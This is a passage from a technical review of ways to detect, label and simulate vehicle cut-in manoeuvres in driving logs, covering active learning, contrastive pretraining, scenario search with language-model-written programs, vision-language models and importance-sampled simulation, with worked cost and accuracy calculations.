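The SVM could classify the test trajectories only if they were on the same map as the training ones, so mTSNE must have used the test trajectories too, though not their labels. The F1 near 1 therefore measures how well the method labels a fixed collection, not driving recorded later. The same limit applies to the search for unknown classes. The paper says the embeddings were trained only on drive-bys, which is possible for an autoencoder, but the mTSNE map must have included the cut-ins.

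A trained autoencoder can convert a new trajectory into a vector straight away, although the vector may be poor if the new roads or sensors differ much from the old ones. A team could also use mTSNE to choose which trajectories to label in one batch, then train an ordinary classifier on the labelled trajectories themselves. That classifier would work on later recordings without the mTSNE map.

*FrameScope* (Zhu and Yoon, 2025) addresses the harder problem of choosing frames while the car is driving. Most active learning assumes that all the data has already been collected, but a car receives each camera frame once, before later frames are available, and can't store or send them all. FrameScope scores each frame as it arrives, favouring frames that differ from earlier ones and scenes in which a lot is changing. The car sends only the high-scoring frames to a larger model in the cloud, which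 labels them.

In this system, a program does the labelling, and the labels are for training the car's vision software. A cut-in lasts several seconds, so a car collecting them would have to keep a short buffer of recent video and save the seconds before the chosen frame as well. Zhu and Yoon aim to keep a model up to date as conditions change, and they contrast this with the aim of Hawk, an earlier system built to collect very rare examples over a slow connection. Collecting critical cut-ins is closer to Hawk's task.

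### Learning from unlabelled video

Another way to reduce labelling is to train a network on unlabelled video first. Nalçakan (2023) claims the first use of this approach to classify vehicle manoeuvres in *Classification of Maneuvers of Vehicles in Front for Driver Assistance Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Turkey.

The labelled data consisted of 875 two-second clips from about 20,000 dashcam videos in the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. Of the clips, 405 showed cut-ins and 470 showed "lane-passes", in which a vehicle passes in its own lane. Before training, a program blacked out everything except the vehicles and the ego vehicle's lane, and kept every third frame.

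In the unlabelled step, the program makes altered versions of each clip. It may rotate the picture by up to 5°, crop it, skew it or mirror it, or speed up part of the manoeuvre and slow down the rest. A network turns each version into a vector. Training pulls the vectors of two versions of the same clip together and pushes those of different clips apart, which is why the method is called contrastive learning. For a version z whose partner is z′, the loss to minimise is

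L = −ln [ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, other)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every other version in the batch, including the partner. The similarity, sim, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and τ is 0.1. Suppose z has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.5 and 0.3 with two versions of another clip. The loss is then −ln(2,981 / (2,981 + 148 + 20)), or about 0.05. If the 0.5 rises to 0.8, z is as similar to a version of the other clip as it is to its partner, and the loss rises to 0.70.

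*Cut-in maneuver detection with self-supervised contrastive video representation learning* (2023), the journal article on the method, points out that the training set can be large because no one has to label the clips. One drawback is that the method treats two different cut-ins as unrelated, so training pushes their representations apart even though they belong to the same class.

In the second step, fine-tuning, the program adds a small classifier to the network and trains both on the labelled clips. Nalçakan did the same with 519 clips from Prevention, a Spanish dataset recorded mostly on motorways. The table gives the accuracy of the best version of each model, averaged over five splits of the data.

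| Training | Berkeley clips | Prevention clips |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled clips only | 90.69% | 89.40% |
| Unlabelled step, then labelled clips | 92.52% | 91.60% |

The gain is about 16 clips out of 875 and 11 out of 519, no bigger than the typical variation between splits of about two percentage points. On the Berkeley clips, all six pretrained versions beat the best version trained on labels alone, so the improvement there is probably real. Results on the Prevention clips are mixed, and one pretrained version scored only 87%.

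Simplifying the picture improved accuracy far more. Accuracy with the original video was at most 59%, only slightly above the 54% from labelling every clip a lane-pass. Showing only the vehicles on a black background raised it to about 70%, and adding the ego vehicle's lane raised it to 92%. Lane information also made a large difference with written rules.

An even simpler model may do better. Nalcakan and Bastanlar (2022), in *Monocular Vision-based Prediction of Cut-in Maneuvers with LSTM Networks*, had already used the same 875 clips without pretraining. For each frame, they gave a small recurrent network just four numbers, which give the position, width and height of the box around the vehicle. With separate networks for vehicles on the left and right, accuracy reached 95.85%. That figure comes from a single test set of at most 175 clips, so its margin of error is about three points and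 it can't be compared fairly with the five-split averages. Still, the result gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method.

The experiments also don't measure how many labels pretraining saves, because the models with and without it used the same labelled clips. To measure this, someone would have to train both with, say, 100, 200 and 400 labels and compare their learning curves.

In both datasets, people had already cut the clips around the manoeuvres, and almost half the Berkeley clips were cut-ins. In the cost model, only 2.6% of clips contain a cut-in. If a classifier correctly recognised 92.5% of the clips with a cut-in and 92.5% of those without, only about a quarter of the clips it flagged would be real cut-ins. Such a classifier could produce a list for people to check, but it could not replace them.

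Contrastive learning now often pairs videos with text. In *Captioning Engine for AD/ADAS Data using Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Chalmers with the driving-software company Zenseact, Johnsson and Müntzing (2026) used written rules to detect cut-ins and an AI model to write captions that mentioned them. After training on the captions, 83% of text searches returned the right video first, up from 25%. People didn't have to write the captions, but errors in the rules can pass into the training data.

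### Data selection since 2025

Recent research mostly asks which clips to use for training a planner, the software that decides where the car should go. The results are a warning against relying on uncertainty alone. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, started with a planner trained on 1,000 ten-second clips and added up to 8,000 from a pool of 31,539. They scored each planner out of 100 on rules such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. With 4,000 added clips, the scores were:

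| How the clips were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| None added | 72.0 |
| Highest entropy | 73.5 |
| At random | 80.4 |
| As different from one another as possible | 83.6 |
| MOSAIC, the paper's own method | 84.3 |

Selecting clips by entropy did far worse than selecting them at random. With only 250 added clips, it left the planner slightly worse than before, possibly because this planner chooses among 16,384 paths, and in many scenes several of them are equally good. High entropy may then mean that the driver had a free choice, which more data can't resolve. The Volvo classifier, by contrast, had only three classes and one right answer for each trajectory. On a second collection, already made up mostly of demanding scenes, entropy was only about one point behind random selection.

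MOSAIC divides the pool into groups, such as cities, and trains planners on small samples from each. It uses these planners to predict how much n clips from a group would improve the score, with a curve of the form a × (1 − e^(−n/τ)), which flattens as n grows. It then repeatedly takes the next clip from the group with the largest predicted gain. It chose clips from Boston and Singapore first, then mostly from Pittsburgh, and left Las Vegas until late. It matched random selection with less than a fifth of the clips.

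A simpler way to get variety is to use information that comes with the recording. In *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) first pick scenes from a mix of day and night, dry and rainy weather, and gentle and abrupt driving. They then train a planner and add scenes in which the planner's internal description of the road and traffic changes most from frame to frame. When trained on 30% of the nuScenes training scenes chosen this way, the planner produced paths that were on average 0.61 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.70 m using all the scenes and 0.78 m using a random 30%.

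Much of the benefit came from the mix of conditions. Using that step alone gave an error of 0.67 m. The researchers caution that distance from the human driver's path may not reflect how well a planner would drive.

The method also keeps only the parts of a scene in which another road user is within 5 m of the ego vehicle. In the motorway example, the gap never falls below about 8 m, so this rule would discard the whole cut-in. Anyone using the method to collect cut-ins would need to replace that limit with one based on headway or time to collision (TTC).

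Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAD* that a clip's value depends on the planner being trained, however rare or difficult the clip is. Their program estimates how training on each clip would change a given planner, and whether that change would move the planner towards what it already does well and away from what it does badly. Adding the quarter of a pool of simulated clips that the program ranked highest raised one planner's score from 84.8 to 88.3. Adding a random quarter raised it to 85.7, and the entire pool to 85.5. The rankings of the same clips also differed greatly between planners.

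Verification needs a different selection of clips, because a set chosen to improve one planner could lose much of its value after a software update and cannot be used to estimate how often cut-ins occur. Suppose 10,000 clips contain 260 cut-ins, and a program selects 500 clips that include 200 of them. Cut-ins then make up 40% of the labelled clips but only 2.6% of all clips. Weighting cannot correct this, because the clips that the program ranked too low had no chance of selection. A team that uses active learning therefore also needs a random sample, labelled separately and kept out of training, to estimate exposure and test the classifier.

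## Searching driving logs with language and vision models

A hand-written rule finds only the scenario it was written for, so someone has to write and test another rule to find cut-ins by motorcycles or cut-ins near a junction. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write the rule as computer code from an engineer's one-sentence description of the scenario. Engineers can also show the video to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and ask it what happened.

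### From a sentence to a program

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) presents RefProg, a method that gives a language model a sentence describing a scenario, some examples and a list of 28 small functions for describing traffic. One function finds vehicles that are changing lanes, for example, and another finds vehicles that share a lane. The model returns a short program that combines the functions, and a computer then runs it over the tracks and map of each recording, or log.

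Using the published functions, a program for "vehicle cutting in ahead of the ego vehicle" could look like this:

```
vehicles = get_objects_of_category(log_dir, category='VEHICLE')
ego = get_objects_of_category(log_dir, category='EGO_VEHICLE')

movers = changing_lanes(vehicles, log_dir)
ahead = get_objects_in_relative_direction(
    ego, movers, log_dir, direction='forward', within_distance=50)
in_lane = in_same_lane(movers, ego, log_dir)

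cut_ins = scenario_and([ahead, in_lane])
output_scenario(cut_ins, 'vehicle cutting in ahead of the ego vehicle',
                log_dir, output_dir)
```

Each function returns a set of tracks and the times when its condition holds. Here `movers` contains vehicles while they are changing lanes, `ahead` keeps those up to 50 m in front of the ego vehicle, and `in_lane` keeps those in the ego vehicle's lane. Finally, `scenario_and` keeps the times when both conditions hold.

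The program has several faults that are easy to miss. Suppose it treats the car in the motorway example as changing lanes from 1.2 s to 3.8 s, and as being in the ego vehicle's lane once its centre crosses the marking at 2.5 s. It then returns only 2.5 s to 3.8 s, which leaves out the moment at 2.0 s when Regulation 157 measures time to collision (TTC). The program also returns cut-outs, because a car leaving the ego vehicle's lane meets every condition during the first half of its lane change. Finally, it doesn't check whether another vehicle is between the ego vehicle and the car changing lanes.

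The first two faults arise because `scenario_and` compares conditions at the same moment, and none of the listed functions can require one condition to follow another. The temporal logic that Ramdhan and colleagues used can express that order. An engineer could add a function that does this, or treat the results as candidate clips and pass the track numbers to a hand-written detector that finds the crossing time.

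### Checking the programs

Davidson and colleagues also built a benchmark for testing such searches. It has 1,000 logs from Argoverse 2, each 15 to 20 seconds long, and 10,000 queries, each of which pairs a description with a log. The described scenario occurs in the log in 7,910 of the queries. People defined only 120 of the queries. For the other 9,880, a language model combined the functions into programs and described each program in words. Running those programs on the dataset's human-made tracks produced the reference answers.

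This generation process succeeded about 70% of the time, according to the later conference version of *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2026). People therefore had to compare each description with its code, watch the clips the code found, and correct the code where necessary. This work took about three minutes per definition and 200 hours in total, which suggests about 4,000 definitions. At the cost model's $20 an hour, it would have cost $4,000.

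A common error was code that handled the typical case but got unusual cases wrong. For "car following a bicyclist", the code looked for a moving car behind a moving bicycle in the same lane, which also matched a car and a bicycle travelling in opposite directions. The cut-in program above makes the same kind of error when it returns cut-outs.

The other common error was to reverse the relationship between two road users. When asked for bicycles in front of a car, the model wrote code that returned the car behind the bicycles. In the cut-in program, swapping `ego` and `movers` in the line that defines `ahead` would return the ego vehicle when it is in front of a car that is changing lanes. The program would still run, so nobody would notice the error until they looked at the clips.

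Code that runs without crashing can still be wrong. Davidson and colleagues found that 0.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs crashed, compared with 2.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs identified the right road users more often.

A team that only wants cut-ins needs one program, or a handful of variants, so it has far less code to check than the benchmark's builders did. Checking takes the same few minutes whether the program searches ten hours of driving or 10,000.

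### Human-made tracks against automatic ones

In Argoverse, the task is to decide whether a scenario occurs in a log, find when it starts and ends, and track every road user involved. The main metric, HOTA-Temporal, scores all of this together from 0 to 100. It is based on HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), the geometric mean of detection accuracy and association accuracy. Detection accuracy is the number of correctly matched boxes divided by the total number of matched, missed and false boxes. Association accuracy measures how consistently a reported track stays with the same road user.

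Suppose a program reports only the second half of a cut-in but places every box perfectly. Half the boxes are missing, so detection accuracy is 0.5. The reported track covers only half of the true one, so association accuracy is also 0.5. The score is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, or 50. A companion metric, HOTA-Track, ignores the start and end times and would give 100.

The score also depends on the position of the boxes. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that the similarity between a reported box and the true one falls to zero when their centres are 2 m apart. The metric averages the results over 19 similarity thresholds. If every box were 1 m off, the boxes would count as matches at only ten of those thresholds, and the score would be about 53 even if the program had found every cut-in at exactly the right time.

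The 2025 and 2026 versions of *RefAV* compare several methods. The automatic tracks come from Le3DE2E, a tracker entered in an earlier Argoverse challenge.

| Method | Human-made tracks | Automatic tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Return every track | 13.3 | Not reported |
| Return every track of the type named in the description | 21.4 | 19.2 |
| Compare pictures of each road user with the description | 24.6 | 17.2 |
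| GPT-5 writes its own code without the functions | Not tested | 37.2 |
| RefProg | 64.8 | 50.1 |

RefProg loses 35 points even with human-made tracks, mainly because its programs don't match the descriptions. It loses another 15 with automatic tracks, so better tracking would remove less than a third of the total shortfall.

Even the score of 64.8 may be too high. Most of the reference answers come from programs built from the same functions as the programs under test and run on the same human-made tracks, so both can make the same mistakes, as in Ramdhan and colleagues' benchmark. People watched the clips that the reference programs returned, which catches false alarms but not scenarios they missed.

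A tracker's general score was also a poor predictor of how well it worked for searches. Valeo4Cast scored higher than two other trackers on ordinary HOTA, but RefProg got its lowest score, 41.7, when it used Valeo4Cast's tracks. A team choosing a tracker should run its cut-in search with each candidate and compare the results.

The comparison with GPT-5 makes the ready-made functions look more useful than they are, because RefProg's score of 50.1 came from programs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When GPT-5 wrote RefProg's programs, the score was 42.3, only five points above GPT-5 working from scratch. The functions did cut model fees from about $78 to about $14, because RefProg needs one program per description, while GPT-5 working from scratch wrote new code for every log.

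The benchmark is a weak test of precise timing because it evaluates tracks only twice a second. Reducing the human-made tracks from ten positions a second to two lowered RefProg's score by only half a point. But in the motorway example the gap shrinks by 5 m in half a second, so a search can score well and still give times that are too coarse for calculating TTC.

### Why the scores halved in 2026

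The organisers ran public challenges on the benchmark in 2025 and 2026. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists all 14 results on the 2026 leaderboard, including the RefProg baseline, which scored about half as much as in the 2025 paper.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RefProg, HOTA-Temporal | 50.1 | 26.3 |
| RefProg, HOTA-Track | 51.1 | 36.2 |
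| RefProg, log balanced accuracy | 71.8 | 70.5 |
| SM-Agent, HOTA-Temporal | 53.4 | 23.3 |
| Best entry, HOTA-Temporal | 53.4 | 38.5 |

Log balanced accuracy, which measures only whether a method picks the right logs, hardly changed, but the baseline was much worse at finding the right road users at the right times.

The challenge organisers increased the number of hand-annotated visual events from 120 to 600, according to the project's code page, *RefAV* (2026). RefProg struggles with descriptions that its functions can't express, such as those involving weather or lighting. The organisers also gave every description some logs that contain the scenario and some that don't, so a program that works on logs containing the scenario can now lose points on the others.

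According to the page, scores are averaged over the unique descriptions, so a rare description counts as much as a common one. The 2025 paper doesn't mention this averaging, so the scoring may have changed too. Nobody has published how much each change lowered the score.

An outdated language model is unlikely to be the main reason. Cao and colleagues report that a simple version of the method scored 22.1 on the 2026 validation set with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.7 with a GPT-5.3 Codex model. Both models are newer than the one that produced the 50.1.

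The change in the test reversed a ranking. SM-Agent, the 2025 winner, had beaten RefProg by about three points but finished three points behind it in 2026. Only scores from the same edition are comparable. There has still been progress, since the best 2026 entry beat the baseline by 12 points on the same test.

Chen and Greer (2026), in *SMc2f*, report a score of 53.1 on the older validation set, where their copy of RefProg scored 40.2. Their score is well above the winning score in the 2026 challenge, but the two are not directly comparable because the challenge used a different set.

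### What AutoMine repaired

In the 2026 challenge, AutoMine, from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, came third on HOTA-Temporal with 36.4 and first on timestamp balanced accuracy with 77.2. Cao and colleagues also measured the effect of each addition to the system on the validation set, and these results are more informative than its rank.

| Version | HOTA-Temporal | Gain | Timestamp balanced accuracy |
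|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a program once | 22.1 | | 67.2 |
| Repair the tracks | 24.0 | 1.9 | 67.5 |
| Improve the functions and add visual ones | 31.5 | 7.4 | 74.6 |
| Run the program and correct it | 34.0 | 2.5 | 76.0 |
| Reword the description | 35.0 | 1.0 | 77.9 |

The first repair joins broken tracks, follows vehicles backwards in time from later frames, and uses a vision-language model to remove false boxes. It raised HOTA-Track by almost five points but HOTA-Temporal by only two. According to Cao and colleagues, it mostly extended tracks the program had already found.

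The largest gain came from two changes made together. The team rewrote the functions to use evidence from several frames instead of one, so a single wrong heading no longer changes the answer. It also added functions that query a vision-language model about things the tracks don't record, such as traffic lights and road surfaces. Finding cut-ins depends mostly on the first change, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the 7.4-point gain came from it.

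Next, a computer runs each program on some logs and sends a summary of the results back to the language model. The summary includes the types of road user found, where they were and how many logs had no results. This helped the model fix reversed relationships, wrong types of road user and thresholds so strict that nothing met them.

That last correction could cause problems in a search for critical cut-ins. If one cut-in in 1,000 is critical, at the Dutch rate only about one 15-second log in 51,000 contains a critical cut-in. A correct program would return nothing from almost any sample of logs, and the model might respond by loosening a correct threshold. An engineer should set the TTC limit in advance and not let the model change it.

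The final step rewrites the description in several ways without changing its meaning, because small differences in wording can lead to different programs. Cao and colleagues forbid substitutions such as "merging" for "changing lanes". People who write labelling instructions also need to avoid such substitutions.

None of these results is a score for cut-ins alone. Such a score would be based on few cut-ins, and probably hardly any critical ones, because the logs total only about 4.2 hours of driving.

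### What balanced accuracy hides

Timestamp balanced accuracy measures how well a program classifies each moment as containing the described scenario or not. It is the average of sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, which is the share of moments without the scenario that the program does not flag. A program that flags every moment therefore scores 50%.

Davidson and colleagues chose balanced accuracy over F1 because the benchmark has unequal numbers of positive and negative queries. That makes sense for the benchmark, where 79% of the original queries are positive and a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.88. In ordinary driving, negatives outnumber positives, and balanced accuracy then hides the false alarms.

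Suppose that 100 of 10,000 clips contain a cut-in. All three programs below have a balanced accuracy of 77%:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cut-ins flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 77% | 77 | 2,277 | 3.3% |
| 55% | 99% | 55 | 99 | 36% |
| 99% | 55% | 99 | 4,455 | 2.2% |

The first program flags 2,354 clips, of which only about 3% contain a cut-in. To reach 50% precision with the same sensitivity, it would need 99.2% specificity. The second program needs the least review but misses almost half the cut-ins. A leaderboard that gives only balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a program raises many false alarms or misses many cut-ins.

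Even the first program could save some money. In the cost model, 2.6% of clips contain a cut-in, and the program's precision would be about 8%. Viewing only the flagged clips would cost about $4 per cut-in found, compared with $13 for viewing every clip, but the program would miss 23% of the cut-ins. If one cut-in in a thousand is critical, only about one flagged clip in 12,000 would contain a critical cut-in.

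The challenge scores average over many scenario types, and a program for cut-ins may do far better than the average. De Gelder and colleagues' hand-written rules had a precision and recall of 92%, though on only 36 cut-ins. A team that already has such rules has little reason to replace them with a program generated by a language model. The model is more useful for adding conditions or writing searches that nobody has a rule for yet.

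### Models that watch the video

A vision-language model can look for things missing from the tracks. Chen and Greer use a simple version as a first filter. They divide each 15-second log into overlapping three-second windows and compare five frames per camera in each window with the description. The program then searches only the five best-matching windows. This filter alone raised HOTA-Temporal from 40.2 to 48.3. Giving the language model similar worked examples added three points, and a final check that compares tracks with the description added two.

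The filter is less suitable for cut-ins than these gains suggest. It averages the frames in each window, which discards their order, so a car entering the lane can look much like one leaving it. It also always keeps five windows, even if the log contains nothing relevant.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the whole method took 24 seconds to search one log for one description, which is faster than RefProg's 43 seconds but still longer than the log itself. At that speed, one computer would need almost four years to search the 21,200 hours of driving that might contain 100 critical cut-ins. Some of the time presumably goes on writing the program, which a team could write once and reuse for every log.

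Deng and colleagues instead use a vision-language model to check scenarios after a program has found them. The model classifies each scenario as real or not from the frames, and the system discards the result for that log if the model rejects it. Their complete system scored 27.9, less than two points above the baseline, and they don't report how much the visual check contributed. A wrong rejection discards a real cut-in, so it would be safer to have a person review the rejected clips.

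*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz, 2026) tested how well more than 25 models understand motion by showing them short sequences of dashcam frames and asking seven questions about each sequence. The table gives F1 scores on five of the questions for Qwen-VL-Max, the most accurate model, and for four people who watched the frames as animations.

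| Question about the ego vehicle or its surroundings | Qwen-VL-Max | People |
|---|---|---|
| Is it moving, stopping or stopped? | 0.90 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Is there a traffic light? | 0.88 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Is it following another vehicle? | 0.60 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Is it going straight, left or right? | 0.14 | 0.42–0.58 |
| Is it speeding up or slowing down? | 0.12 | 0.27–0.32 |

The model did about as well as people on questions that can often be answered from a single picture, but much worse on questions about direction and acceleration. Recognising a cut-in also depends on movement, although the study didn't include questions about cut-ins.

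Over all seven questions, Qwen-VL-Max was right 57% of the time and the best person 65%. Part of that gap comes from the format, because the model saw still frames arranged in a grid. Two people who saw the same kind of grid scored 54% and 57%. This comparison excludes a third person who saw the grid and one who watched animations, because their published figures are identical in every column, probably through a copying error. The reference answers are also questionable because they come from the dataset's written captions, not from sensor measurements. This may be why even people did so badly on acceleration.

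Accuracy was 59% with frames a second apart but 51% with frames 0.2 s apart, presumably because neighbouring frames looked too similar. Using three or four frames instead of one improved accuracy by nearly a third, but adding more did not help. Frames a second apart may be enough for recognising a cut-in, but the crossing time still has to come from the track.

These results are already dated. The study tested no models newer than 2025, and it left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it refused to answer more than 90% of the questions. The challenge entries used models released before July 2026. Later models may do considerably better, so a team should test a current one on its own labelled clips before ruling it out.

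Recent labelling projects still divide the work between people and models. For *AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of over 11 hours of unusual driving situations, Qwen3-VL labelled the general context, including the weather. People identified traffic events, chose the road users that mattered most, and recorded what each was doing and about to do. Models also wrote explanations, with GPT-5.2 handling the more complicated scenes. People reviewed a random half of the context and event labels, and a second annotator checked every choice of important road users.

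NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* (2026), a newer competition, tests video search more directly. It opened on 31 July, and its public leaderboard was due to close on 20 November. According to NVIDIA, the test has about 2,000 descriptions and more than 600 videos, and each system returns a ranked list of matching clips. A ranked list suits a fixed labelling budget, because labellers can start at the top and stop when the money runs out. But 600 videos are too few to show how many false alarms a search would raise in thousands of hours of ordinary driving.

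### Mobileye's account of its own search system

Mobileye described its search tool Meteor in a trade-press article, CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战* (2026). Meteor uses several AI agents to search millions of hours of recorded driving. It starts with a failure, such as an undetected obstacle on the road, and suggests a cause, for example that the driving system overlooks low objects that blend into the road surface. It then writes search queries for similar scenes and tests whether the driving system fails in those too. If it does, Meteor collects more examples for training.

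For cut-ins, the same process could start with a vehicle that the system detected too late and search for others that came out of the same blind spot. This would help find the close cut-ins that ordinary detectors tend to miss, provided the recording shows the failure in some way.

The article gives no precision, recall or cost for Meteor, so it cannot be compared with the public methods. Mobileye also designed Meteor to find repeated failures and improve training, not to count events, so a team could not estimate exposure from its clips.

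## Generating and simulating cut-ins

A search can only return cut-ins that a car has recorded, and critical ones are too rare to fill a test programme. A simulator can produce thousands in an afternoon, already labelled, because the program that creates each cut-in specifies which vehicle moves and when. This could avoid most of the labelling cost, but the saving depends on what the simulation is for.

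### A cut-in as two numbers

The simplest model describes a cut-in by the gap between the vehicles, called the range R, and the rate at which that gap changes, called the range rate Ṙ, both taken at the moment of the lane change. Ṙ is negative when the vehicles are closing, so TTC is −R/Ṙ. In the motorway example, R is 20 m and Ṙ is −10 m/s when the tyre is 30 cm over the marking. The simulator starts two vehicles in that state, usually keeps the front one at a constant speed, and runs the driving software in the rear one to see whether they collide.

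If x stands for one combination of range and range rate, the crash rate per cut-in is

P(crash) = Σ P(crash | x) × P(x), summed over all x.

The first factor is how well the vehicle handles case x, which a simulator can measure. The second is the share of real cut-ins that resemble x, a form of exposure that comes from labelled recordings.

### Importance sampling

Simulating each type of cut-in as often as it occurs on the road is slow. As with road counts, estimating a crash rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes. If one cut-in in 1,000 ends in a crash, that requires about 96,000 simulated cut-ins.

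Importance sampling takes far fewer tests than sampling cases at the rate they occur. The tester picks dangerous cases more often than they occur, then corrects for this by weighting each result. If case x occurs with probability P(x) and is tested with probability q(x), its weight is P(x)/q(x). The estimated crash rate is the summed weights of the tests that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of tests.

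In this invented example, a tester runs 1,000 tests:

| Kind of cut-in | Share of real cut-ins | Chance of a crash | Tests | Weight | Crashes | Crashes × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0 | 200 | 4.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Close | 0.009 | 0.02 | 400 | 0.0225 | 8 | 0.18 |
| Critical | 0.001 | 0.50 | 400 | 0.0025 | 200 | 0.50 |

The last column adds up to 0.68, so the estimate is 0.68/1,000, or 0.00068. This equals the true rate, 0.009 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.50. In practice the number of crashes would vary by chance, and 1,000 tests would give a margin of error of about ±20%. Without importance sampling, the same margin would take about 141,000 tests.

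Critical cut-ins are a thousandth of the traffic here but account for almost three-quarters of the crash rate. If the labelling program missed half of them, perhaps because they came out of the blind spot, their weight would be 0.00125 instead of 0.0025. The crash-rate estimate would then fall to 0.00043, which is 37% too low. Running another million tests would not correct it, because the error is in the weight.

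*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to cut-ins. Its data came from a trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which 98 cars carried a camera system that measured lane markings and distances. A program found 403,581 lane changes up to 75 m ahead of these cars. The model used only the 173,692 in which the gap was closing.

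One method of simulating cut-ins fits curves to the reciprocals of the distance between the vehicles (1/R) and the time to collision (1/TTC), which puts the dangerous cases in the long tail. To create a cut-in, the program takes the other vehicle's speed from the recordings, draws values of 1/R and 1/TTC from the curves and calculates the ego vehicle's speed. A search procedure adjusts the curves to make risky cut-ins more common. With this method, 1,000 simulated miles can stand for an estimated 2 to 20 million real ones.

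Exponential and Pareto distributions fitted 1/TTC almost equally well, and Zhao and colleagues chose the exponential for simplicity. The choice makes little difference for typical cut-ins but could make a large one for rare ones. With an exponential distribution, 0.0045% of values are more than ten times the mean. With a Pareto distribution that has the same mean and an assumed shape parameter of 0.2, 0.19% are, about 40 times as many.

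*Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) replaced the single curves with piecewise curves, which made the evaluation more accurate and more efficient. So the result depended partly on the choice of curve, even with 400,000 recorded lane changes.

Zhao and colleagues measure range when the other vehicle's centre crosses the lane marking. In the motorway example, the ego vehicle is already braking by then, so a simulation that starts from this state gives the vehicle under test a slightly easier cut-in than the recorded driver faced.

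### A library of 342 cases

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, use a grid instead of fitted curves. They took 414,770 cut-ins from the same Michigan programme and sorted them by range, in 2 m steps up to 90 m, and by range rate, in 0.4 m/s steps from −20 to 10 m/s. That gives 45 × 76 = 3,420 cases. (The paper prints 47 × 76, but its total is right.)

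Feng and colleagues can't know in advance which cases will make the vehicle under test crash, so they first run a surrogate, a simple mathematical model of a driver, through every case. They multiply the surrogate's crash probability in each case by the case's exposure, or how often it occurs in real driving. The 342 cases that score above 1/3,420 form the library. A case can fall below the threshold because the surrogate handles it well or because it is very rare. The 342 scores sum to more than 0.1, which, taken literally, implies that the surrogate crashes in over 10% of real cut-ins. Either the surrogate drives very badly or Feng and colleagues rescaled the scores before applying the threshold.

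Nine in ten tests come from the library. The rest come at random from the other 3,078 cases, to check whether the vehicle fails where the surrogate did not. If one of these other cases makes up 0.5% of real cut-ins, a crash in it has a weight of 0.005/(0.1/3,078), or about 154, so a single crash could dominate the estimate.

The paper's main contribution is a library that adapts to the vehicle. After 50 initial tests, a statistical model estimates where the vehicle and the surrogate behave differently, then picks 50 more tests that should reduce the error most. A final 21 tests measure the crash rate.

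| Method | Tests for a margin of ±20% | Recorded cut-ins used |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases as often as they occur | 190,000 | 414,770 |
| Fixed library | 2,090 | 414,770 |
| Adapted library | 121 | 414,770 |

The adapted library was consistent across 100 repeats, needing an average of 121 tests with a standard deviation of 18. The number of tests fell by a factor of 1,570, but the number of recorded cut-ins stayed the same. Checking those cut-ins by hand would cost about $2.3 million at the cost model's $5.50 each.

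Feng and colleagues did not try the method with fewer recordings, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If the ±20% is a 95% margin, 190,000 tests imply a crash rate of about one in 2,000 cut-ins. In that case, only about 210 of the recorded cut-ins are of a kind in which this vehicle crashes. A count of 210 has its own margin of about ±14%, which is not included in the ±20% because that margin is calculated as if exposure were known exactly. With a hundredth of the recordings, the count would be about two, and the true crash rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the estimate to 3.6 times the estimate.

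False alarms could distort the estimated crash rate even more. A detector with 99.9% precision could still triple it. If 0.1% of the 414,770 cut-ins were tracking errors that looked like a slow car close ahead, they would add about 415 false cases to the 210 real ones.

Simulation can at least show which labels are worth checking. A person could review the 210 cut-ins and a few thousand similar ones, and leave the other 410,000 or so to the program. At five minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take 250 hours. That would remove most of the harmful false alarms but would not recover any cut-ins the program missed.

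### Testing with 5, 10 or 20 cut-ins

A computer can run 2,090 tests overnight, but on a test track even 121 tests are a lot. Few-shot testing chooses a small, fixed number of tests together as a set instead of drawing them at random.

*Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate a vehicle's crash rate from a small set of tests, each representing the cases nearest to it. If a test represents 0.2% of real cut-ins, a crash in that test adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated crash rate. A program adjusts the set to minimise the largest error in the estimate across four surrogate drivers, which range from cautious to aggressive. The large safe region needs only a few tests, so the program places most tests where the surrogates behave differently from one another.

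With 20 tests, the average error was 0.00085. The paper gives the vehicle's true crash rate as 0.0003, but this is probably a misprint for 0.003. If the rate were 0.0003, an estimate of zero would have been more accurate than the method. In their follow-up paper, Li and colleagues also report almost the same errors for this method on a vehicle with a rate of 0.00297.

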